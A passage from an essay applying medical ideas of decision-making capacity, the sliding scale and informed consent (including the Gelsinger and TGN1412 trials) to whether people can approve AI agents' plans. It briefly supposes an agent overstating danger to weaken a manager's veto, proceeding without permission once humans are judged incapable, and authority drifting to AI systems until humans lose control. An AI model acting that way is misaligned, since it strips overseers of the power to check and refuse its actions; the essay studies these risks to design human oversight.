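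| Where does the 1% come from? | It is the agent's own estimate, and nobody has run this software at a working station | "They tested it" |
| What happens if you refuse? | The old software keeps running and the company goes without the 8% saving | "We'd fall behind on safety" |
| It is 3 a.m. and a station has stopped. What do staff do? | Run the pumps by hand and restore the old software | "The agent will sort it out" |

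The last question is the most useful because the manager has to apply the information to something the request may not have described. The third checks for a mistake like that of the cancer patients who thought researchers had already proved their treatment to be the best. If the agent's supplier randomly assigned two versions of the software to stations to compare them, a manager might assume that the agent had picked the better version for each station. That mistake would be even closer to the therapeutic misconception, because the manager would be treating an experiment as a service.

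If the manager fails, someone should explain the plan again in different words and repeat the test. If the manager fails a second time, as a third of the people in the biobank study did, the company should give the decision to someone else or leave the old software in place. The company could not do this for every small request, so it would have to reserve the test for actions that could do serious harm or that staff could not easily undo.

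Whoever marks the test also needs to know the right answers. At the water company, an engineer could probably work out what staff should do at 3 a.m. But the laboratory director's agent predicts a change in another model's goals that people have no concept for, so no person would know the right answers. The director might repeat the agent's explanation word for word, and a human examiner still could not tell whether the director had understood it.

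## What it takes to be able to decide

A person who misunderstands a proposal may have heard a poor explanation, or may be unable to follow even a good one. Decision-making capacity is an ability, and understanding is the result of using it on a particular occasion. Most of the trial participants who could not explain randomization had capacity. If a patient with capacity misunderstands, the doctor should explain again, but if the patient lacks capacity, someone else has to decide.

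The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes misjudging a patient's capacity in either direction as a moral failure. Treating an incapable patient as capable leaves them unprotected, and treating a capable patient as incapable takes away their power to direct their own life.

### Four abilities

In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four abilities in the legal standards for capacity. A patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for their own situation, and reason with it.

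Any of the four abilities can fail while the others are intact. Imagine four patients with gangrene, each told that they may die without an amputation. A woman who has had a severe stroke understands everything and has decided, but she cannot speak, blink or move to communicate her decision. A man with dementia clearly says yes and gives a sensible reason for trusting surgeons, but he cannot grasp that the operation would remove his foot. Another woman accurately repeats the diagnosis and the surgeon's advice, then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed, because she does not believe that the facts apply to her. Her story comes from a real case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to illustrate a failure of appreciation. The last patient believes the surgeon and wants above all to live, but he refuses the operation and cannot see that his refusal conflicts with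 that wish.

Appreciation is hard to judge because people reject a diagnosis for many reasons. A Christian Scientist may believe that only prayer can heal, and doctors have to distinguish that belief from being out of touch with reality. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock also wanted patients to be able to imagine what each outcome would feel like. Psychologists have found that most people predict such feelings badly, so applying this requirement strictly would disqualify much of the population.

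### A twenty-minute interview

Grisso and Appelbaum later built the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview based on the four abilities. The interviewer prepares a description of the patient's condition and options, presents it in parts, and after each part asks the patient to explain it in their own words. Other questions test how the patient interprets the information.

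| Ability | What the patient has to do | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain the condition, the treatment, and its benefits and risks | 6 |
| Appreciation | Say whether they think they have the condition and whether treatment might help them, and why | 4 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options, describe how they would affect daily life, and give reasons that fit the choice | 8 |
| Choice | State a preference | 2 |

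The interviewer does not add up the scores or apply a pass mark. The woman who expected her feet to heal might score 6 for understanding and 0 for appreciation, and high scores elsewhere would not make up for the zero. At least 23 instruments exist for assessing capacity, but six test only understanding, and she might have passed those. Appelbaum (2007) recognised in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* that no tool is perfect. A clinician still has to judge whether a low score for appreciation reflects a delusion or a reasonable distrust of the diagnosis.

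### What the law presumes

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has capacity. Anyone who disagrees must show that the person more likely than not lacks it. They cannot rely merely on the person's age, appearance or medical condition.

Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. A patient with moderate dementia may be able to choose which daughter should speak for her but unable to compare two kinds of chemotherapy, and she may manage better at home than on a strange ward. Doctors once assessed capacity with a test of mental state in which patients say where they are and count back from 100 in sevens. They now consider this too general, because a patient can be bad at subtraction and still know whether she wants an operation. For each decision, doctors must still judge that a patient either has capacity or lacks it, because they need to know whose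 answer to act on.

An unwise choice does not prove incapacity either. Doctors used to infer incapacity from a refusal of treatment they thought beneficial, so patients were free to decide only as long as they agreed with their doctors. Assessors now look at how a patient reached the decision. Someone who has been on dialysis for years, with no prospect of a transplant, may choose to stop and die because she finds her life unbearable. Most dialysis patients choose to continue, but her choice follows from what she cares about.

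Charles Culver and Bernard Gert thought this approach too permissive. They described a severely depressed patient who refused electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, although it had helped her before and nothing else had worked. Her refusal fit her priorities at the time, since she preferred death to the treatment. Culver and Gert would have found her incapable of deciding because most reasonable people would judge her choice irrational. Their view has some appeal in this case. But most reasonable people might also judge that the dialysis patient should continue treatment, and a test that can overrule her gives little protection to anyone with unusual values.

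Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Retaining it briefly may be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice. A person who can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures counts as able to understand the information.

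A person who fails one of these tests lacks legal capacity only if the inability results from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain", which may be temporary. A stroke, dementia or drunkenness can qualify. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, Coventry City Council's guide for residents, explains that everyone has trouble deciding from time to time and that the law is about more than this ordinary difficulty. A sober, healthy patient who doesn't understand a surgeon's jargon therefore has capacity, and the surgeon needs to explain further.

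### After a finding of incapacity

Before treating a patient as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them decide. These may include using pictures, waiting until a sedative wears off or bringing in someone the patient trusts. If the patient is likely to recover capacity, anyone deciding for them must consider when that is likely to happen, since some decisions can wait.

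If a patient can't make a decision even with support, a surrogate decides for them. In many places the surrogate is usually a relative. English law lets people choose an attorney in advance through a lasting power of attorney, and a court can appoint a deputy. If there is neither, a doctor may treat the patient without anyone's consent after taking reasonable steps to assess capacity, if the doctor reasonably believes that the patient lacks capacity and that the treatment is in their best interests. The doctor is still liable for negligence and must respect any valid refusal the patient made in advance.

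A surrogate can try to make the choice the patient would have made, which lawyers call substituted judgment, or the choice that would be best for the patient. English law uses the second standard, called best interests, but includes much of the first. The decision-maker must consider the patient's past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would have influenced their choice, and the views of people close to them. The decision-maker must also encourage the patient to take part and consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

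Patients who lack capacity can still care about things. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people in the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease still have values, though they are too confused to act on them effectively. She thought others should usually help them pursue what they value now, even if this conflicts with an earlier written directive.

### Can a healthy adult lack capacity?

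The water company's manager cannot follow the agent's code but can still be capable of deciding, just as a patient can be capable of consenting to surgery without understanding the surgeon's technique. The manager can understand that homes may lose water for more than a day, accept that this could happen to the company's own customers, weigh it against an 8% saving and say no. An assessment like the MacCAT-T would show no impairment in the manager's ability to make this decision.

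The laboratory director has a harder decision, because one of the consequences to weigh is a change for which people have no concept. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, or as Buchanan and Brock wrote, competence is always "competence for some task". Because decisions vary in difficulty, one could be too difficult for every human being. If no explanation would enable the director to weigh the change, the director lacks the capacity to make this decision, however healthy and clever they are. A medical diagnosis is not supposed to settle whether someone can decide, and on this argument good health should not settle it either.

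The argument depends on there being such plans. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that there will be, because a full explanation of a decision resembles a mathematical proof and can be arbitrarily complex. One of its examples suggests a way around the problem: a chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. Many players could not have found the sequence, but they know what checkmate is and whether they want it. The director can likewise decide despite complex reasoning, as long as the outcome is intelligible. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that outcomes will always be intelligible. He sees no reason to be confident that humans could learn to understand everything important, and points out that after a century physicists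 still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a similar question by imagining that cognitive enhancement had made a large group of people far more intelligent than everyone else. They would surpass an ordinary adult by as much as that adult now surpasses someone the law treats as incompetent. *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the introduction to a book that includes Wikler's essay, reports that he distinguished a relative view of competence from a threshold view. He tentatively concluded that the enhanced might sometimes have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically.

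On a threshold view, a patient does not lose the capacity to decide just because her surgeon is far more intelligent than she is. But a group of more intelligent people could make ordinary decisions harder. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers whether "superenhanced" beings might be entitled to set up political institutions too complex for ordinary humans to take part in, as adults already set up institutions too complex for children. People could then fall below the threshold without any change in their own abilities.

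Under English law, the director does not lack capacity, because the director has no impairment of mind or brain. One reason for this rule is that ignorance is the normal starting point, and the law expects the doctor to remedy it through disclosure. According to *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), informed consent became a special standard in medicine and research because ordinary people presumably could not understand these subjects without explanation.

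The threshold for capacity is also low by design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of capacity that doesn't count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time should be rejected for that reason alone. *Law Informs Code* (2022) adds an example from the courts, where judges rule on disputes even though they know far less than the parties and don't match their cognitive capacity.

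These replies do more to show that the director keeps the right to decide than that the director can decide well. Unlike a judge, who hears expert witnesses from both sides, the director has no experts to call. If no explanation could make the choice understandable, it is odd to blame the agent for poor disclosure. The test of capacity was set so that most adults would pass, to protect their freedom to run their own lives. That is a reason for letting people make choices they may get wrong, but it gives no assurance about a choice that nobody understands.

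Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two judgments. A psychiatrist can testify about what a patient is able to do, and a judge can separately decide whether to let the patient choose. The director may lack the ability in the psychiatrist's sense, but taking the decision away can still be wrong.

### Who would decide instead

Surrogacy helps a patient with dementia because a surrogate, such as her daughter, can understand the decision. If no human can understand an AI agent's plan, replacing the director with another person doesn't help. The only candidate who understands the plan better may be the agent that proposed it, or another AI system that the director is no better able to check. A finding that the director lacks capacity could therefore become a reason for the agent to proceed without the director's permission.

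English law already lets the same doctor judge that a patient lacks capacity and then treat them, but relatives, other doctors and judges can dispute both decisions. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such checks depend on both sides having roughly equal cognitive abilities. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can monitor the bank's performance and take the power back. This relationship may be reversed with a far more capable AI system, which would understand its supposed overseers much better than they understood it.

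Even if the agent understood more, that would not entitle it to decide. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". An agent might be excellent at predicting what a plan will do but indifferent to what the director values. It would also be judging its own proposal.

Some people would welcome the transfer. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for handing decisions to philosophically reflective AI systems, which it considers likelier than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit moral catastrophes. Suppose that is right. It would be a reason for people to choose to delegate, and a lasting power of attorney shows what such a choice requires. The person must have capacity when signing, may limit the attorney's powers, and can revoke them for as long as capacity lasts.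 Someone who loses authority through a finding of incapacity has none of this control. (The attorney must also be an adult individual or, for property alone, a trust corporation, so an AI system could not currently take the role.)

Authority might also shift to AI systems without any finding that humans lack the capacity to decide. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes people handing decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters, until humans no longer control the future.

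An AI surrogate trying to follow the director's wishes would also have to work out what the director would want if they could understand the decision. Conitzer illustrates this problem with a story about humans who serve ants. A council of humans has to work out what the ants would want if they could understand human knowledge. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council can't ask the ants, and Conitzer doubts that the question even has an answer, because ants that understood spaceships would have to be different from what they are. By contrast, a daughter guessing what her mother would say about an amputation can at least draw on years of conversation about pain, independence and death.

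### Support before substitution

The rule that patients should get help making a decision before a surrogate makes it for them applies to AI approvals better than surrogacy does. If the decision can wait, the laboratory could give the director several months to learn the missing concept. It could also employ people who can follow at least part of the agent's work. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that societies need to keep a community of such people, because otherwise fewer people will be able to tell when a proof is incomplete or answers the wrong question.

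The agent can also change the proposal. A surgeon cannot make a patient's disease simpler, but the agent can look for a training method whose effects the director would understand, even if that method works less well. The laboratory could require this search before anyone discusses whether the director is able to decide.

People may lose a lot if AIs can take only actions that people understand. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug because ants couldn't understand it, and many colonies collapse.

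## Whether riskier choices demand greater ability

A patient may be unable to make a decision because it is too complicated. Many bioethicists think the ability required should also rise with the danger, a view they call the sliding scale. They would require greater ability of a patient who refuses a life-saving operation than of one who chooses between two painkillers, even if the operation is easier to understand. An English court endorsed this view in *Re T* (1992): "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." An AI agent's most consequential plans may be both complicated and dangerous, so a strict sliding scale could leave no human able to approve them.

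### Three levels of ability

According to *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022), the debate seems to have begun in 1984, when the bioethicist James Drane proposed a model for assessing patients that distinguished three levels of ability. Drane wanted to avoid both shutting capable patients out of their own treatment and leaving incapable ones to suffer from bad decisions.

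| Level | Decision | What the patient must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Accepting a safe and effective treatment for a serious illness | Be aware of the situation and go along with the treatment | A feverish, muddled patient accepts antibiotics for pneumonia |
| Middle | Accepting or refusing a treatment with doubtful benefits or substantial risks | Understand the illness and the options, and choose between them | A patient with advanced cancer decides whether to try more chemotherapy |
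| Highest | Making a choice that looks very dangerous to doctors and most other people | Appreciate what the choice means and justify it from their own beliefs and values | A patient with bacterial meningitis refuses antibiotics |

Buchanan and Brock described a continuous range instead of three levels. In a passage that Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, quote, they wrote that the standard "depends in large part on the risk involved". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

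1. An assessment of capacity settles whether a patient's own choice will stand or someone else will choose for them.
2. The relevant abilities come in degrees, so doctors have to decide how much ability is enough.
3. A low threshold lets some patients harm themselves through choices they were unable to make properly. A high threshold takes decisions away from some patients who could have made them.
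4. As the expected harm from a choice grows, failing to protect a patient becomes worse relative to overriding one.
5. The threshold should therefore rise with the expected harm.

The fourth premise needs more defence than it usually gets. Overriding a patient also gets worse as the stakes rise, since forcing an operation on someone who would rather die is far more intrusive than choosing their painkiller. If the two wrongs grew at the same rate, the threshold for ability would stay the same.

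Bromwich and Millum illustrate the appeal of the scale with Medhi, an imaginary man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years. He cannot remember the difference between donating blood and plasma long enough to compare them, so a strict test of the four abilities would stop him from donating either. He also has leukaemia, and wrongly believes that an early trial of an experimental drug is meant to cure him. Most people would let him give blood but not decide about the trial, and a threshold that rises with risk produces both results.

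Of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 supported a threshold for capacity that varies with risk. Another 12 rejected this but supported having doctors demand stronger evidence of capacity when the risk is higher, and seven supported neither view. For riskier choices, Buchanan and Brock wanted both a higher threshold and greater certainty that the patient meets it.

Some psychiatrists apply the scale in practice. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study across three jurisdictions, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. An assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The new information was about the food rather than her mind, although the assessor and the psychiatrist might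 have disagreed even without it.

### Able to accept but not to refuse

The philosopher Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that the scale could make a patient competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. In Drane's table, the feverish patient needs only the lowest level of ability to accept antibiotics, but the highest to refuse them if refusal would probably kill him. Buchanan and Brock accepted this consequence. Many legal systems have a similar rule for adolescents, who can consent to treatment but cannot always refuse it. The philosopher John Harris called the idea "palpable nonsense", arguing that anyone who understands a choice well enough to accept treatment must also understand it well enough to refuse.

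Ian Wilks defended the asymmetry with the example of a moderately skilled acrobat, who might be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Gita Cale thought that tying competence to outcomes brought the assessor's values into what should be a judgment about the patient. Cale also distinguished lowering a standard from checking less carefully whether someone meets it. Doctors who readily let a patient accept treatment may not have checked the patient's competence. Wilks replied that there was no real difference, because a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard for passing it.

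Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, tried to resolve this dispute by separating how difficult a decision is from how serious its consequences are. The title comes from an Eddie Izzard comedy routine in which the Church of England runs an inquisition and offers its victims "cake or death". The choice is very easy, but one answer is fatal. Lawlor argued that we can reasonably require more ability from someone who chooses death than from someone who chooses cake, even though the person is no less able when choosing death.

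However, Lawlor agreed with Cale about checking. He imagined a man who is asked to choose between cake and death, and says "death" because he doesn't know the English word and hopes it is less fattening. If this man had said "cake", he still would not have understood the question, so no standard could sensibly count him as competent. Giving him cake would be fine anyway, because his incompetence would do no harm.

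This example also suggests a simpler explanation of the original intuition. "Death" is such a strange answer that it is evidence of a misunderstanding. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) makes a similar point about arithmetic, where a wrong answer is some reason to doubt that a person can do the sum. Danger may therefore be a reason to check a person's ability more carefully without changing how much ability they need.

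Den Hartogh thinks Wicclair's objection defeats only some versions of the scale. Recognising a patient's authority over a decision means accepting whichever answer they give. If a patient lacks the ability needed to refuse an operation, their acceptance would not be valid either, and doctors would still need a representative's consent. But a dangerous option can raise the ability required for the whole choice. A patient might have the authority to choose among three reasonable treatments but lose it if the doctor adds a much more harmful fourth.

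Lawlor also warned about dishonesty. If doctors already know that a patient meets their standard for accepting a treatment but not for refusing it, they are pretending to offer a choice when they ask for the patient's decision, because only one answer will count. They can avoid this if they have not yet assessed the patient. For example, a nurse offering treatment to a 76-year-old man can truthfully tell him that she will go ahead if he agrees, but that a refusal may lead to more questions about his ability to decide.

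### Is there a reason to connect risk with ability?

Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker replied to Lawlor in 2022 that nobody can rationally use a scale of risk to set a standard on a scale of difficulty. *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (Douglas, 2022) summarises their case. They noted that people often face hard choices between safe options and easy choices between dangerous ones, so risk is a poor guide to difficulty. They also suspected that the tightrope example rests on a confusion between competence and safety, since a net makes the acrobat safer but no better at walking the rope.

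Bromwich and Millum describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life and wants it for that reason. Doctors also offer an extra X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. She cannot weigh the small chance of finding a mistake against the cost and a slight long-term risk of cancer, but she agrees because it sounds like a good idea. Doctors using a sliding scale might judge her unable to decide about the surgery, because refusing it is so dangerous, but able to decide about the X-ray, even though she understands only the decision about surgery.

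Even if riskier choices should require greater ability, it is unclear how much greater. *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?* mentions a proposal that accepting a treatment should require more ability as its risks grow, and refusing it should require more as its benefits grow. But it notes that researchers have not properly defined or quantified the level of risk. For example, a doctor who knows that an operation has a 2% death rate cannot convert that figure into the score for understanding that a patient would need.

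Douglas accepts that the ability a person needs may not depend on risk, but he argues that the test for it should. Doctors are never sure how able a patient is or how much ability autonomy requires, so any test will sometimes pass patients who cannot decide and fail patients who can. If an incapable patient passes and accepts treatment, she will probably benefit, because doctors are supposed to offer only treatments that are good for their patients and are fairly reliable judges of this. If she passes and refuses, she will probably miss something she needed. Doctors should therefore test refusals more strictly.

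Let *p* be the probability that a patient is able to make a decision, *H* the harm of honouring a decision they were unable to make, and *D* the wrong of overriding one they were able to make. The expected harm of honouring the decision is (1 − *p*)*H*, and the expected wrong of overriding it is *pD*, so doctors should honour it if *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *D*). If *H* and *D* are equal, doctors need to be more than 50% sure that the patient is able to decide. If *H* is nine times *D*, they need to be more than 90% sure. The second case requires better evidence of the patient's ability, but not greater ability.

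This explains most of the sliding scale's appeal without claiming that danger makes a decision harder. But it cannot justify every result people want from the scale, because doctors sometimes already know as much about a patient's abilities as they will learn.

### Giving up the concept

Fogal and Schwan's *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* describes two such patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are 40, have a history of moderate paranoia and mania, and have an infected toe that doctors want to amputate. Both refuse, partly because their paranoia makes them distrust the doctors. They are equally able to decide, and their decisions are equally complicated. But Hansel also has diabetes and a respiratory disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's would be treatable.

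Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule Hansel but not Gretel, although the two patients govern themselves equally well. A fixed threshold cannot give this result, because both patients would pass or both would fail. A sliding scale gives it only by declaring that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. That declaration conceals the doctors' actual reason for overruling Hansel, which is that they decided saving his life matters more than respecting his choice.

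They would therefore drop the concept of capacity. Doctors would measure how autonomous a decision is, using a validated scale with no pass mark, and openly weigh the result against the patient's welfare and values, the harms of treatment, and fairness. A decision would always stand if it were autonomous enough, at a level most adults could reach. Den Hartogh likewise wants doctors to admit that they are weighing several things at once. Culver and Gert, in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, had already argued that incompetence is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify overruling a refusal.

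Doctors who are free to weigh everything might overrule patients more often. Fogal and Schwan reply that doctors already make these trade-offs when they assess capacity. If the doctors had to record that they were overruling Hansel to save his life, he or his family could at least dispute that reason, rather than having to argue about his mental capacity as they do now.

Bromwich and Millum keep the concept but divide it in two. They think anyone who can value things has the power to give permission, but only someone who can take responsibility for their decisions has a right not to be overruled for their own good. A person with dementia might therefore be able to permit something that her caregivers are still entitled to prevent.

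### Experimental treatments

The sliding scale has particular trouble with experimental treatments if difficulty and risk both raise the threshold for ability. Suppose a leukaemia patient has to choose between standard chemotherapy and a new drug. The drug is riskier, and its effects are harder to grasp because nobody has worked them out yet. She should therefore need more ability to choose the drug than to choose chemotherapy, but it is unclear what she would have to be able to understand.

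If a patient must understand what an untested drug will do to her, nobody has enough ability to consent, including the researchers who designed it. Doctors could then never test a new treatment on consenting patients. If she only has to understand what researchers have found so far, she has less to learn than she would about chemotherapy, which has decades of evidence on survival and side effects, so the decision requires less ability. A patient too confused to compare two standard treatments might then be able to agree to an untested drug, the choice in which she most needs protection.

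Lawlor's separation of difficulty from consequences partly resolves the problem. The patient has to grasp a few simple facts: nobody knows whether the drug works, it might kill her, and she can have chemotherapy instead. Because the stakes are high, she must grasp them very firmly, which many adults could do. It is less clear what it would mean to weigh them well, since she has to compare a known chance of survival with a danger that nobody can estimate.

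### Plans that nobody is able enough to approve

A strict sliding scale would prevent any human from approving the laboratory's new training method. Because the stakes may be enormous, the director would need to understand very well how the method changes the model's goals, but people have no concept for that change. As agents became more capable, the scale would disqualify people from approving more and more plans, starting with the most consequential.

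Excluding the director would be less of a wrong than excluding a patient. Buchanan and Brock weighed protection against a patient's control over their own life. The director has no similar right to make a bad decision about the laboratory's models, and the water company's manager has no such right over other people's water. *D* is therefore small in both cases, which favours demanding strong evidence of ability. The main drawback of being strict is that good plans may not be carried out because nobody is allowed to approve them.

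One alternative is to require stronger safeguards for riskier choices, rather than greater ability. The water company could give its manager the same kind of test for every serious request and add safeguards as the risk grows. For example, it could install the rewrite at one station first, which would expose about 5,000 people on average instead of 200,000, and keep the old software ready to restore. This approach is honest in the way Fogal and Schwan wanted, because the company doesn't have to pretend that its manager becomes less able whenever an agent proposes something bigger.

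Safeguards like these work only if someone can judge whether they reduce the danger. A trial at one station would not reveal a fault that appears only when all 40 stations interact. Some plans also cannot be tried on a small scale or undone. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get every copy back.

The other way to avoid the problem is to require less ability to refuse an AI action than to approve it. This reverses the usual medical asymmetry. Douglas's case for testing refusals more strictly depends on doctors usually offering treatments that are good for their patients, but the water company has much less evidence that its agent's proposals are good for it, especially when a proposal is unlike anything the agent has done before. The company's present software also works, so it would lose only an energy saving through a confused refusal, while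 a confused approval could cut off the water supply.

Wicclair could object that a manager who cannot make the choice is no more able to refuse than to approve. The company need not dispute this, because a refusal, unlike an approval, gives the agent no new permission. The company should also follow Lawlor's advice about honesty and tell the manager beforehand that a refusal will stop the plan, while an approval will lead to a test. If it knows that nobody could pass the test, it should stop asking for approval.

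### When refusing is dangerous

This asymmetry works well as long as doing nothing is fairly safe. Suppose instead the agent reports that attackers have broken into the pumping network. It proposes installing its rewrite at all 40 stations tonight. It estimates a 1% chance of a supply failure lasting over a day if the manager approves, and a 30% chance if the present software keeps running.

The manager is now in Hansel's position, since refusing is the dangerous choice. If any refusal stops the plan, a manager who has misread the request could expose 200,000 people to thirty times the risk. The medical version of the scale would require more ability from a manager who refuses than from one who approves. Den Hartogh's version would raise the threshold for the whole choice, because one of the options is so dangerous. A higher threshold doesn't help if nobody meets it, because the present software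 will keep running while the company looks for someone who does.

But the 30% is the agent's own estimate. If the company made it harder for the manager to refuse whenever the agent reported an emergency, the agent could weaken the manager's veto by overstating the danger, deliberately or by mistake. A surgeon can exaggerate too, but a second surgeon can check the claim by examining Hansel's toe.

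The company should therefore make refusal harder only when someone other than the agent can confirm that doing nothing is dangerous. Its security staff may be able to find the attackers in the network logs even if they cannot understand the new software. A refusal could then go straight to a second person for review instead of being final. Confirming the attack would not show that the rewrite will stop it, so the reviewer would still have to treat the 1% figure as unverified.

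The company can also prepare a safer way to refuse. If staff have practised disconnecting the stations and running the pumps by hand, the manager can reject the rewrite without leaving the attackers in control. If a power grid is failing within seconds, there may be no time for this. Its operators would have to decide beforehand, while they can still refuse safely, which emergency actions the agent may take without asking.

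## Consenting to risks nobody knows: first-in-human trials and the Gelsinger case

A first-in-human trial is the first study in which researchers give a new intervention to people. The researchers cannot disclose every material risk, because they are running the trial partly to find out what the risks are. The water company's manager is in a similar position to a trial participant, since nobody has run the agent's software at a working station.

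Participants may be ignorant of a trial's risks in three ways. A withheld risk is one that researchers know about but do not disclose. An uncertain risk is one they can describe but whose probability they cannot estimate with confidence. An unimagined harm is one that nobody has thought of. Researchers can deal with withheld risks by being honest, but they can only warn participants about uncertain risks and admit that there may be unimagined harms.

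### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, from Tucson, Arizona, had too little ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme the liver needs to dispose of ammonia. Steinbrook writes in *The Gelsinger Case* that only about half of those born with OTC deficiency live to age five without a liver transplant. Gelsinger had a milder form because some of his cells carried a normal copy of the gene. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it, but in December 1998 a build-up of ammonia put him in a coma.

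In 1999, aged 18, Gelsinger joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had disabled an adenovirus so that it could not reproduce, and used it as a vector, or carrier, to take a working OTC gene into the liver. They wanted to find a safe dose and did not expect to improve anyone's long-term health. They had considered enrolling dying newborns, who had the most to gain, but worried that parents in such a crisis could not choose freely. Adults with mild disease could give better consent, but they had more to lose. Gelsinger's father remembered him saying that at worst he would die and help doctors save sick babies.

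Gelsinger was the eighteenth and last participant, and the second to receive the highest of six doses, which was 300 times the lowest. On 13 September, doctors infused the vector into the artery supplying his liver. About 18 hours later he was jaundiced and his mental state had changed, which had not happened to any other participant. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, his blood began to clot throughout his body, and his organs failed. He died 98 hours after the infusion.

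The consent form warned that the virus might inflame the liver, which could be life-threatening. But it omitted animal results that the FDA (2002), the American drug regulator, listed in a letter to James Wilson, who had developed the vector and sponsored the trial. In October 1998 the team had given the vector to a monkey, which developed the same clotting disorder within two days. The researchers had to put down two other monkeys that had received related vectors. They enrolled more participants without adding any of this to the form. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999) reports that regulators also accused them of deleting a mention of animal deaths from the form.

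The form also omitted the side effects seen in human participants. Most had chills, nausea and vomiting, and some had severe liver reactions. Five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson assured the university's ethics board that "all participants have remained well".

Under the trial's own rules, Gelsinger should not have received the vector when he did. The limit for blood ammonia was 70 micromoles per litre, and his was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. The researchers had also promised the FDA that any man would go third in his dose group, because men with the disease could be more fragile. Gelsinger went second. These failures resemble the operation on Mohr's left ear, because Gelsinger had agreed to a trial with certain safety rules and the researchers ran one that departed from them.

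Wilson had founded Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries, and he and his family owned 30% of it. The consent form disclosed in one sentence that he, the university and Genovo had a financial interest in success, but not how large it was. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson was due to receive stock then worth about $13.5 million.

Gelsinger's family sued and settled in November 2000 for an undisclosed sum. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital where one of the researchers worked each paid the government a little over half a million dollars. They and the researchers denied the allegations, but Wilson agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death*, 2005). Wilson later accepted that several allegations had merit and took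 responsibility for the failures (Wilson, *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, 2009).

| Fact | Kind of ignorance |
|---|---|
| Monkeys had developed a severe clotting disorder | Withheld risk |
| Earlier participants had severe liver reactions | Withheld risk |
| Wilson's stake in Genovo was large | Partly withheld, and a reason to doubt the team's judgment of the risks |
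| Gelsinger's ammonia was over the limit | The doctors knew this, but its effect on his risk was uncertain |
| A dose 17 times lower than the one that harmed monkeys might still kill a person | Uncertain risk |
| He reacted far more violently than a woman who had received the same dose | Closest to an unimagined harm |

Only the last row gives much support to the university's claim that nobody could have foreseen the death. Wilson said the team did not promptly report the newer monkey results because it thought they added nothing to what regulators already knew about similar deaths from an older vector. Even if that was a reasonable scientific judgment, it did not justify keeping the monkey deaths from participants. Someone who accepts a theoretical risk of death may feel differently after learning that monkeys have died.

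### A harm that the tests could not detect

In March 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. Its developers hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). Within 90 minutes the men were in agony from a "cytokine storm", a flood of the signals that cause inflammation. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost fingers and toes.

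NIBSC, a British government laboratory, describes its investigation in *TGN1412 10 years on* (2016). Its scientists found nothing wrong with the batch. Nothing happened when they mixed the drug with human blood cells, but when they dried it onto a plastic plate with a hair dryer and then added the cells, it provoked a stronger reaction than the best stimulant in the laboratory. Monkey cells did not react this way even on the plate, so testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger.

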